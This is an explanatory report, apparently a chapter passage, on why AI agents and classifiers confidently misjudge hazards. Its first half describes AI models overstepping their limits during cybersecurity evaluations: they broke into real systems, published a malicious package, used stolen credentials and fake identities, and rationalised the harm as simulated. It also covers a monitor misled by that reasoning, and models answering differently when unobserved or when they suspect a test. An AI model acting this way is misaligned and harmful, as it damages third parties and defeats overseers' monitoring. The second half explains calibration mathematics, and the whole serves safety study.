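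Another experiment made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the cases. The three models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, acted less often than before but still went ahead about half the time. Warning them that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

A false reassurance had a larger effect and, unexpectedly, made the models less likely to act. When the requester claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the models acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, down from 20 to 23. In Shang and colleagues' test, by contrast, models had adopted a user's description of a customer file as standard marketing information. The results may differ because the claim about the missing record conflicted with what the tools returned, which gave the models a sign that something was wrong. Without such a claim, a missing record may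 give them nothing to react to.

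## Agents that took live systems for a simulation

An agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation has a reason to treat any action on it as harmless, because nothing in a simulation belongs to anyone. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had mostly described those systems as part of the exercise. Unlike the public record of the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's records included the models' reasoning. Anthropic could also rerun the models from chosen points with the evidence changed.

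### The exercises and the open connection

Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that the model had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in the environment, which the testing company Irregular had built, left a connection open, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs that found six in which a model had got into real systems. The September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a seventh that the first search had missed.

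The models therefore started with a false statement about where they were, and the prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website alone doesn't show that a model has left the exercise. Assuming a simulation was reasonable at first, but the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models kept encountering evidence against that assumption.

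| Model | How it classified the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets inside a sealed replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | It used up its token budget |

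Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Before doing so, it noted that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing to the real site would not be acceptable. One action later, it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections, which were genuine, and because the systems showed a date in 2026. The date is a poor reason, since any live system will show a later date than a model's training data. Fifteen outside systems then installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It described the scanners that had installed the package as scripted actors.

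The research model was more careful at first. Its target machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured, and the model went looking for it on the open internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model decided that it was inside a replica, assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets, and broke into one. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

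Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it correctly classified a live system as real but wrongly treated it as in scope. It found a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and its reasoning described the company's website and users as real. When Anthropic paused the record at various points and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, most often explaining that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. But when asked who exactly had given permission, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

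The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It never described its surroundings as simulated. It referred to the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and considered that they might belong to someone else in only 1%. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

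### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system at all. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet after only about 1% of its actions. After 72% of them it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and after the other 27% it did not address the question.

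Part of this gap comes from the design, because the copies had to answer a question that the model in the run could ignore. Even among the outputs on which the model did take a view, it called fewer than 2% real. The comparison is fairer for the research model, because it covers the period in which that model was itself trying to settle the question. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real, while the model had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous.

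The copies also lacked the prompt, and a model that has been promised an isolated network has some reason to doubt what it sees. Bayes' rule shows how far that doubt should go:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{sim} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{sim})} \times \frac{P(e_1 \mid \text{real})}{P(e_1 \mid \text{sim})} \times \dots \times \frac{P(e_n \mid \text{real})}{P(e_n \mid \text{sim})}$$

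The left side is the odds that the system is real after the model has seen $n$ pieces of evidence, $e_1$ to $e_n$. Suppose that, given the prompt, the internet has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, and that each output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Five outputs multiply the odds by 1,024, bringing them to about even. Ten outputs raise them above 1,000 to 1 in favour of the internet being real.

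This form of the rule assumes that the outputs are independent, which is not entirely true. The best defence of the models' conclusion is that a simulation good enough to fake one website can probably fake the next, so the tenth realistic page should count for less than the first. But Mythos 5 went through email providers, payment processors and a search for cryptocurrency, which few designers would build into an exercise. It treated such signs as proof of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". An agent that reasons like this sets every ratio in the formula at 1 or lower, so no amount of evidence can lead it to conclude that the systems are real.

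Mythos 5's answers to questions also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The share should have risen, because the model had meanwhile collected more evidence that the internet was real. It recovered to about 30% near the end, after the software replaced the model's long context with a summary for the second time, but it had fallen after the first replacement.

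### What changed the models' actions

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its target was simulated, in which case it should hold back when the target looked real. The test cut the record at a chosen action, edited the output just before it, and let the model continue for five turns. When the cut came as the model was about to commit to publishing the package, signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, stayed at about 45%.

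When the edited output stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. These results fit a model that holds back only when the evidence that a system is real is close to conclusive. For an action that could harm strangers, much weaker evidence should be enough to stop it.

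When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers also asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% to suit what it was doing.

Reminders worked only briefly. At points near harmful actions, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the most recent message, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% after one turn of the model's own activity, 45% after two and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

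In July, Anthropic had thought that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The reminder experiment gives some reason to doubt that one instruction would hold for 30 hours, but it did not test this, because every replay began in the middle of an attack. An instruction given at the start might still have prevented the first wrong action, even if it could not stop a model after a thousand of them.

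The label had a much larger effect on the research model. The researchers replayed the moment when it had recognised the real company, and sometimes wrote the first words of its reasoning themselves.

| Change to the replay | Replays in which the research model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | 100% |
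| Neutral opening | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The model always backed off when it started from the correct label and never did when it started from the wrong one. The 5.5% stopping rate also makes its original decision to stop less encouraging. In July, Anthropic had presented that decision, with caveats, as a hopeful sign because the newest of the three models had behaved best. But in replays of up to ten actions, the same model usually carried on. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200. If it reasons the same way each time, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

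Evidence that the company was real made little difference to Opus 4.7, as one would expect if the model already knew this. It acted against the target in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with a registration record showing that the business was several years old. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read from the system without changing anything. A firmer note from the user cut the rate to zero.

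One other change removed much of the pressure to misjudge the evidence. The researchers told the research model that it could use a command to end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason and a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In replays that started when the model found its target missing, it used the command within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. Without the command, the model kept going even when the researchers showed it only unmistakable signs of a real internet. It never attacked the systems that showed those signs, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

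### A mistaken category or a rationalisation

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether the models mistook real systems for simulations or were rationalizing actions they would have taken anyway. Accurate information should correct a mistake, but it may only lead a model that is rationalizing to give more plausible excuses.

In its July report, Anthropic described Claude as acting under a false belief and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. The false prompt gave this account some support, but the main evidence for it was that the models had called their surroundings a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which it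 defines as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Whether this counts as misclassifying a hazard seems to depend on the model. The research model comes closest, because its actions depended on its belief that the systems were simulated, although it was biased in reaching that belief. It was also the most willing to admit this bias. When asked how it had handled the evidence, it conceded at least some bias every time, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it had permission to do and barely examined the question. Mythos 5 is the hardest to excuse, because its stated view could change from "simulated" to "possibly real" with little effect on its actions.

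Even so, a model can rationalise without knowingly hiding the truth. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone. The model did acknowledge possible harm more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when the researchers described their question as a private note that operators would not read. The gap suggests that the expected audience affected its answers, but most of the private answers still denied any harm.

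Anthropic also used two of its tools to examine the models' internal activity. One turns the activity into a written description, and the other scores how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of them the first tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The second tool detected activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in a matched control (8.2%).

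This evidence is weak, and Anthropic treats it that way. The first tool can produce false details. Some of its descriptions refer to "building a justification for continuing", but at those points the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may only have been summarising the text. The tool gave a stable signal of this kind in only 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. The replays are much stronger evidence because they measure what the model did.

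The wrong label could also mislead other software, whatever its cause. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor, a second model that reads records afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not help in every case. In the research model's record, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning.

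### A British test with deliberate internet access

In a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, the institute had intentionally given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so a false promise of isolation cannot explain what happened. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on security challenges in July 2026. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

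In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated public software project, and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Some of the instructions were faulty and made the challenge look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, since the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

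Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model could tell that these people were real. They took the summary the agent was working from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

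After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But when it was working on the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

SafeActBench measured a similar gap between answering and acting in customer service and finance, but here the model had the same facts both times. A direct question may make a model consider something it would otherwise overlook. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, the models failed to raise the danger rather than arguing it away.

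When Mythos 5 did argue, its arguments were often bad. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning alone would probably produce some mistakes in the other direction, so this one-sided pattern is good evidence of bias, although the researchers decided which arguments counted as invalid.

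Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in just three, all of them Claude models.

In May 2026, Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. Google said that Gemini ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real, and cited this as a reason it had not disclosed the incidents earlier. Stopping all three times is more encouraging than the research model's single stop, but Gemini recognised its mistake only after breaking in, and replays would be needed to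 show how reliably it stops. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar intrusions in tests by Irregular. In OpenAI's case, as with Opus 4.7, a fictional target shared its name with a real website.

### Whether newer models improved

Anthropic built simulated versions of these situations to compare its models. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted scope. In another, a model could not finish ordinary technical work without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. A third set, of 12 scenarios not used in training, measured biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

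| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | about 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | about 1.6 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on all three measures. However, the older Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions less often than either of the newest models, even though its reasoning was more biased. Mythos 5 took such actions almost four times as often as Opus 4.7, although its reasoning was slightly less biased. Biased reasoning therefore can't fully explain why Mythos 5 took them so often. Persistence and skill at getting past obstacles may matter as much.

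The absolute rates are probably too high, because the software that ran these tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A more serious problem is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. A model that attacks a system it has correctly identified as simulated might still leave real systems alone, although Mythos 5 had not left them alone.

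If a model thinks "this is only a simulation", a test can overstate the danger. The same model might instead suspect that someone is testing its behaviour, and the test can then understate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues never saw Opus 5.5, a later model, continue the attack. They think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be undergoing an alignment test, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

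According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI mainly disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised the evaluation. Both could be true. Mythos 5.1's behaviour on Anthropic's original records is modest evidence for real improvement. When it took over at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the package, it declined to proceed about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But each replay lasted only one turn, and in the research model's record Opus 5 almost never held back.

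Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its environment as a simulation. This seems right, because models also described the live internet that way. Evaluators who discounted such runs would be relying on a classification that has been wrong on live systems.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff, and UK AISI is also sharing its records. METR's separate review of 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on that August report, so it does not settle what happened in these runs.

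### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of the bias in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, but found no single cause. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models. For example, a model might argue that a forbidden shortcut was fine because the tests would not check for it. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the rewards did not generally reinforce the habit.

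One pattern resembles the incidents more closely. In some tasks on websites or a computer, a fault blocked the intended solution, and models tried workarounds such as guessing passwords or inventing data. They sometimes justified this by saying that the website was only a mock-up. Early in Mythos 5's training, this happened in about 0.65% of episodes of this type, far more often than in the other models Anthropic measured. By the end of training, the rate had fallen to 0.14%. Across all of Mythos 5's training episodes, it was about 0.025%.

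In training, the models were right that the websites were fake. Almost everything a model encounters there is simulated, so "simulated" is usually the correct answer when it is unsure. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards that answer. The bias becomes dangerous when a model is used on real systems, where most of what it encounters is real. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Opus 5 had a higher rate late in training than Mythos 5 (0.21%) and still behaved better in the tests.

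The best evidence about a remedy comes from two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with early forms of a new set of tasks and one without. A legitimate obstacle made each task impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there were weak signs that the tasks made the model lazy.

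Later, Anthropic retrained Mythos 5 from a point midway through its training, using a wider range of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 at that point to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 in the released Mythos 5. The comparison covers only 12 scenarios and measures reasoning rather than harm. Anthropic now doubts that the tasks caused the laziness and considers leaving them out a mistake.

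## Why training makes the wrong label confident

During training, a network learns both which label to choose and how confident to be. Some features of ordinary training make its probabilities too high, even on new data of the same kind. Others give it probabilities that fit the training data but not the conditions in which people later use the network. A test on new data of the same kind would reveal the first problem but not the second.

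### Cross-entropy and the score gap

Developers train most classifiers by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy loss. For a single training example, the loss depends only on $p_y$, the probability that softmax gives to the correct category $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The loss is zero when $p_y$ is 100% and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Training changes the network in small steps that reduce the loss, so what matters is how the loss responds to each score $z_k$. Differentiating the formula gives

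$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for every other. A negative value means that training will raise the score, and a positive value means that it will lower it.

Suppose a training image shows a carton, and the warehouse robot's network gives it a score of 2 for "carton" and 0 for "person". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the network already picks the right label. But the gradient for the "carton" score is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, so training keeps raising that score and lowering the other. The gradient would reach zero only at a probability of 100%, which would require an infinite gap between the scores.

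The network can widen the gap without learning anything about cartons. If it triples the numbers in its last layer, the scores become 6 and 0, confidence rises from 88% to 99.8%, and the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.002. If a new image of a crouching worker had the same original scores as the carton, the tripling also raises the network's confidence in the wrong label to 99.8%, with no new evidence.

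Cross-entropy does not in itself favour overconfidence. If ten training images were identical and nine had the label "carton", the average gradient for "carton" would be $p - 0.9$, and training would settle at the correct 90%. But real training images are nearly all different, and a large network can fit each one separately, with a target of 100% for its label. The network learns a level of confidence that suits the training images, which it almost always gets right, and then applies it to new images, where it is less accurate.

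*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a network to sort small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, dogs and cars. By the end, its average loss on the training pictures was 0.0068, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.3% for the correct label. On 1,000 pictures not used in training, its average confidence was 98.1% but its accuracy was 92.4%. This was one network trained once, so the size of the gap may be different in others. Developers can limit the gap with weight decay, a penalty on large numbers inside the network. Gogulapati used mild weight decay, and the network was still overconfident.

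With two categories, tripling the scores inflates the confidence percentages, which makes them misleading, but it doesn't change the order of the cases. Someone who ranks the cases by confidence can still find the doubtful ones.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network assigns nearly all its probability to one label when the input is far enough from anything it trained on. It does this even when the object fits none of the available labels, although it could instead divide its probability evenly among them.

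Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each category's score is a straight-line function of the input. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on

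$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the score of category $k$, and $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed within the region. The gap between two categories' scores therefore grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax probabilities depend only on these gaps, so the highest probability approaches 100%. With two categories, if the gap is 1 at some distance, the confidence is 73%. Ten times further out, the gap is about 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%, although the input resembles the training data less.

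The theorem has several conditions:

- The network's scores must be straight-line functions within each region. This covers the usual layers of image networks, provided that they use ReLU or its close variants.
- No two categories' scores may respond to the input in exactly the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since an ordinary trained network would hardly ever break it.
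- The result holds for almost every direction, rather than all of them.
- The input must be able to grow without limit.

The last condition is the most restrictive. Pixel values have a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training photographs, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. Many language models also use other kinds of units. The theorem is more useful as evidence that training does not automatically make a model less confident on unfamiliar inputs than as an explanation of any particular accident.

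In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score shrinks as the input moves away from stored training examples, so the probabilities far away are nearly equal. Dividing all of a ReLU network's scores by a constant does not remove the problem, because the network is as confident as before about an input slightly further out. Hein and colleagues instead added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. In the stronger version, they also searched near each noise image for the variant that produced the highest confidence. This lowered confidence on noise and unrelated pictures, with about the same accuracy on the original task. The method may do less for the unfamiliar objects that matter most to a car, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road, because they look nothing like noise.

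### Rare hazards

A network can also be confident in a wrong label because that label was nearly always right in training. Suppose a hospital trains software on data from a screening programme in which one person in 1,000 has a dangerous disease. A scan then shows a sign that is 50 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. By Bayes' rule, this sign multiplies the odds of disease by 50, which raises the probability from 0.1% to only about 5%.

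| Share of people with the disease | Odds before the scan | Odds after the scan | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 50 to 999 | about 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 50 to 9 | about 85% |

In the screening programme, the software is right to call this person healthy with 95% confidence. Then the hospital installs it in a clinic for people with symptoms, where one patient in ten has the disease. The software still labels the same scan "healthy" with 95% confidence, but of every 100 patients with such a scan, about 85 are ill. It would change its label only if the evidence for disease were stronger than 999 to 1.

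The estimates are easy to correct if the new base rate is known and the disease looks the same in both groups. If the odds of having the disease rise from 1:999 to 1:9, multiplying each estimate of the odds by 111 corrects it. But a base rate can change before anyone measures the new one, for example when a coordinated group starts sending threats on a forum that rarely had any.

Training on an artificially large share of hazards causes the opposite error. If half the training scans showed the disease, the model would assign a 98% probability of disease to a scan with the same sign. In the screening programme, about 95% of the people it flagged on that evidence would be healthy.

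The effects of inflated scores and rare hazards compound. A hazard probability of 5% is above the 2% threshold at which the warehouse robot would have slowed down. If training has also tripled the gap between the two scores, the probability for the same case falls to about 0.01%, and the robot doesn't slow down.

The arithmetic is certain, but we don't know how many real errors it explains. The clearest sign of its effect is in moderation. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed the extra weight they had given to rare harms, one small network blocked about half as many harmful prompts. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it suggests that its models lean towards "simulated" because almost everything in training is simulated. A model trained on one real system for every 999 mock-ups would need very strong evidence to classify a website as real.

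### Shortcuts and wrong labels

Sometimes a network learns a pattern that appears with the right label in the training data but isn't part of the object. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures that Gogulapati also used. These networks still made confident predictions when 95% of the image was hidden and people could recognise nothing in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, another standard collection, pixels from the borders alone were enough to train and test a network. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* reports that a network can reach over 90% confidence based mainly on the borders.

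These patterns really do occur in the collections. For instance, pictures of boats might usually have water along the edges. Cross-entropy rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether it belongs to the boat or to the sea, so the network's confidence comes from learning its training data accurately. The network will do well on test pictures from the same collection because they contain the same patterns.

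The experiments show that the remaining pixels are enough for a confident label, but they don't show that a network relies on those pixels when it has the whole picture. The chest X-ray network is better evidence of harm, because it did much worse on the hidden subtype of patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain. Averaging several networks and randomly hiding parts of the input during training each reduced the reliance on meaningless pixels.

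A network can learn the error directly from wrong labels. Suppose annotators mark nine out of ten veiled threats as harmless because they are working quickly. A network that fits those labels well will give each veiled threat a 90% probability of being harmless. If the developers test it on labels from the same annotators, nine in ten of its answers will match, and its calibration will look perfect. The developers would need better labels to see that it misses every one of these threats.

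A missing label can do the same damage. Software that builds training labels from radiologists' reports may record a small fracture as absent if the report doesn't mention it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists mistakes in the training text as one cause of language models' false statements, since models can repeat them. Later training removes some of these mistakes, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

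### Why next-word training can give good calibration

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. It uses the same cross-entropy loss that makes image classifiers overconfident, yet the resulting base models are often well calibrated.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the idea of an easy improvement. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by moving some probability from that answer to the others. If all the other answers count as one, the average loss falls from 0.696 at 70% confidence to 0.673 at 60%. Pretraining should find such a simple change, so a fully trained model should have few such gaps between confidence and accuracy. Kalai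 and colleagues make a similar argument. They show that one basic measure of miscalibration equals the slope of the loss when the model's higher probabilities are scaled up or down. Where the loss is at a minimum, the slope is zero, so the measure is zero too.

Both arguments concern a model's loss on text in general, rather than on examples it has memorised. This probably explains the difference from image classifiers. A language model is trained on so much text that it cannot memorise the next word of every passage, and overconfident guesses increase its loss. Part of Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is still a conjecture, because they fully proved only one step.

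They tested it in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

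The explanation holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. A model that has to work through a mathematics problem usually can't do this. Base models that reasoned step by step were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, although it often made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers.

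Kalai and colleagues prove that even a calibrated base model must make some mistakes about arbitrary facts, facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Whether "orders_db" is a company's live database is also an arbitrary fact, so an agent can't infer it from general knowledge of databases. A well-calibrated agent would at least be unsure, but developers don't usually deploy base models as agents.

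### How later training changes confidence

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions, give answers that people like, and solve problems. OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related versions of Mistral-7B to see which kind of training worsened calibration. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version that had also learned to imitate example answers, which again uses cross-entropy. A third version, which had then learned from pairs of answers in which one was preferable, was much worse calibrated. Learning from preferences rewards a model for favouring the better answer, but doesn't require its probabilities to match how often it is right.

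Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards has a similar gap. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. A program gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 0.58 and each incorrect one about −1.73. Training pushes the model towards the correct answer until it gives that answer every time. If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the average and nothing changes. The method therefore doesn't make a model less sure of a wrong answer that it always gives.

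Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the result in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Its overconfidence error, which counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 31.2% to 36.2%, even though its reasoning became more accurate.

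Ma and colleagues also argue that this is unavoidable without a term that rewards variety. Their argument shows that the reward never discourages a model from concentrating its probability on one correct response. They go too far in stating that the best possible policy under such a reward always gives a single correct response a probability of 100%, because a model that spread its probability over many correct responses would earn the same maximum reward. They also prove that improving accuracy can work against improving calibration in an already overconfident model. If the model tends to be more confident in correct responses, making those responses more likely also raises its average confidence.

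Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the effect depends on which questions are used to test the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, removed some of those paragraphs, and asked the model to state its confidence. They then tested it on six other sets of questions.

| | Base model | After right-or-wrong training |
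|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% |
| Calibration error on the trained task | 53% | 37% |
| Average accuracy on other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| Average calibration error on other tasks | 40% | 46% |

The model apparently learned to answer more questions correctly and to be certain about every answer, which would explain why its calibration seems to improve on the trained task. If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. The trained model got 37% of answers wrong on the trained task and 46% on the others, and its calibration errors match these figures exactly. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

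The base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated. This does not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' results, because they measured how often a base model repeats an answer, and a model can have sensible probabilities without being able to describe them in words.

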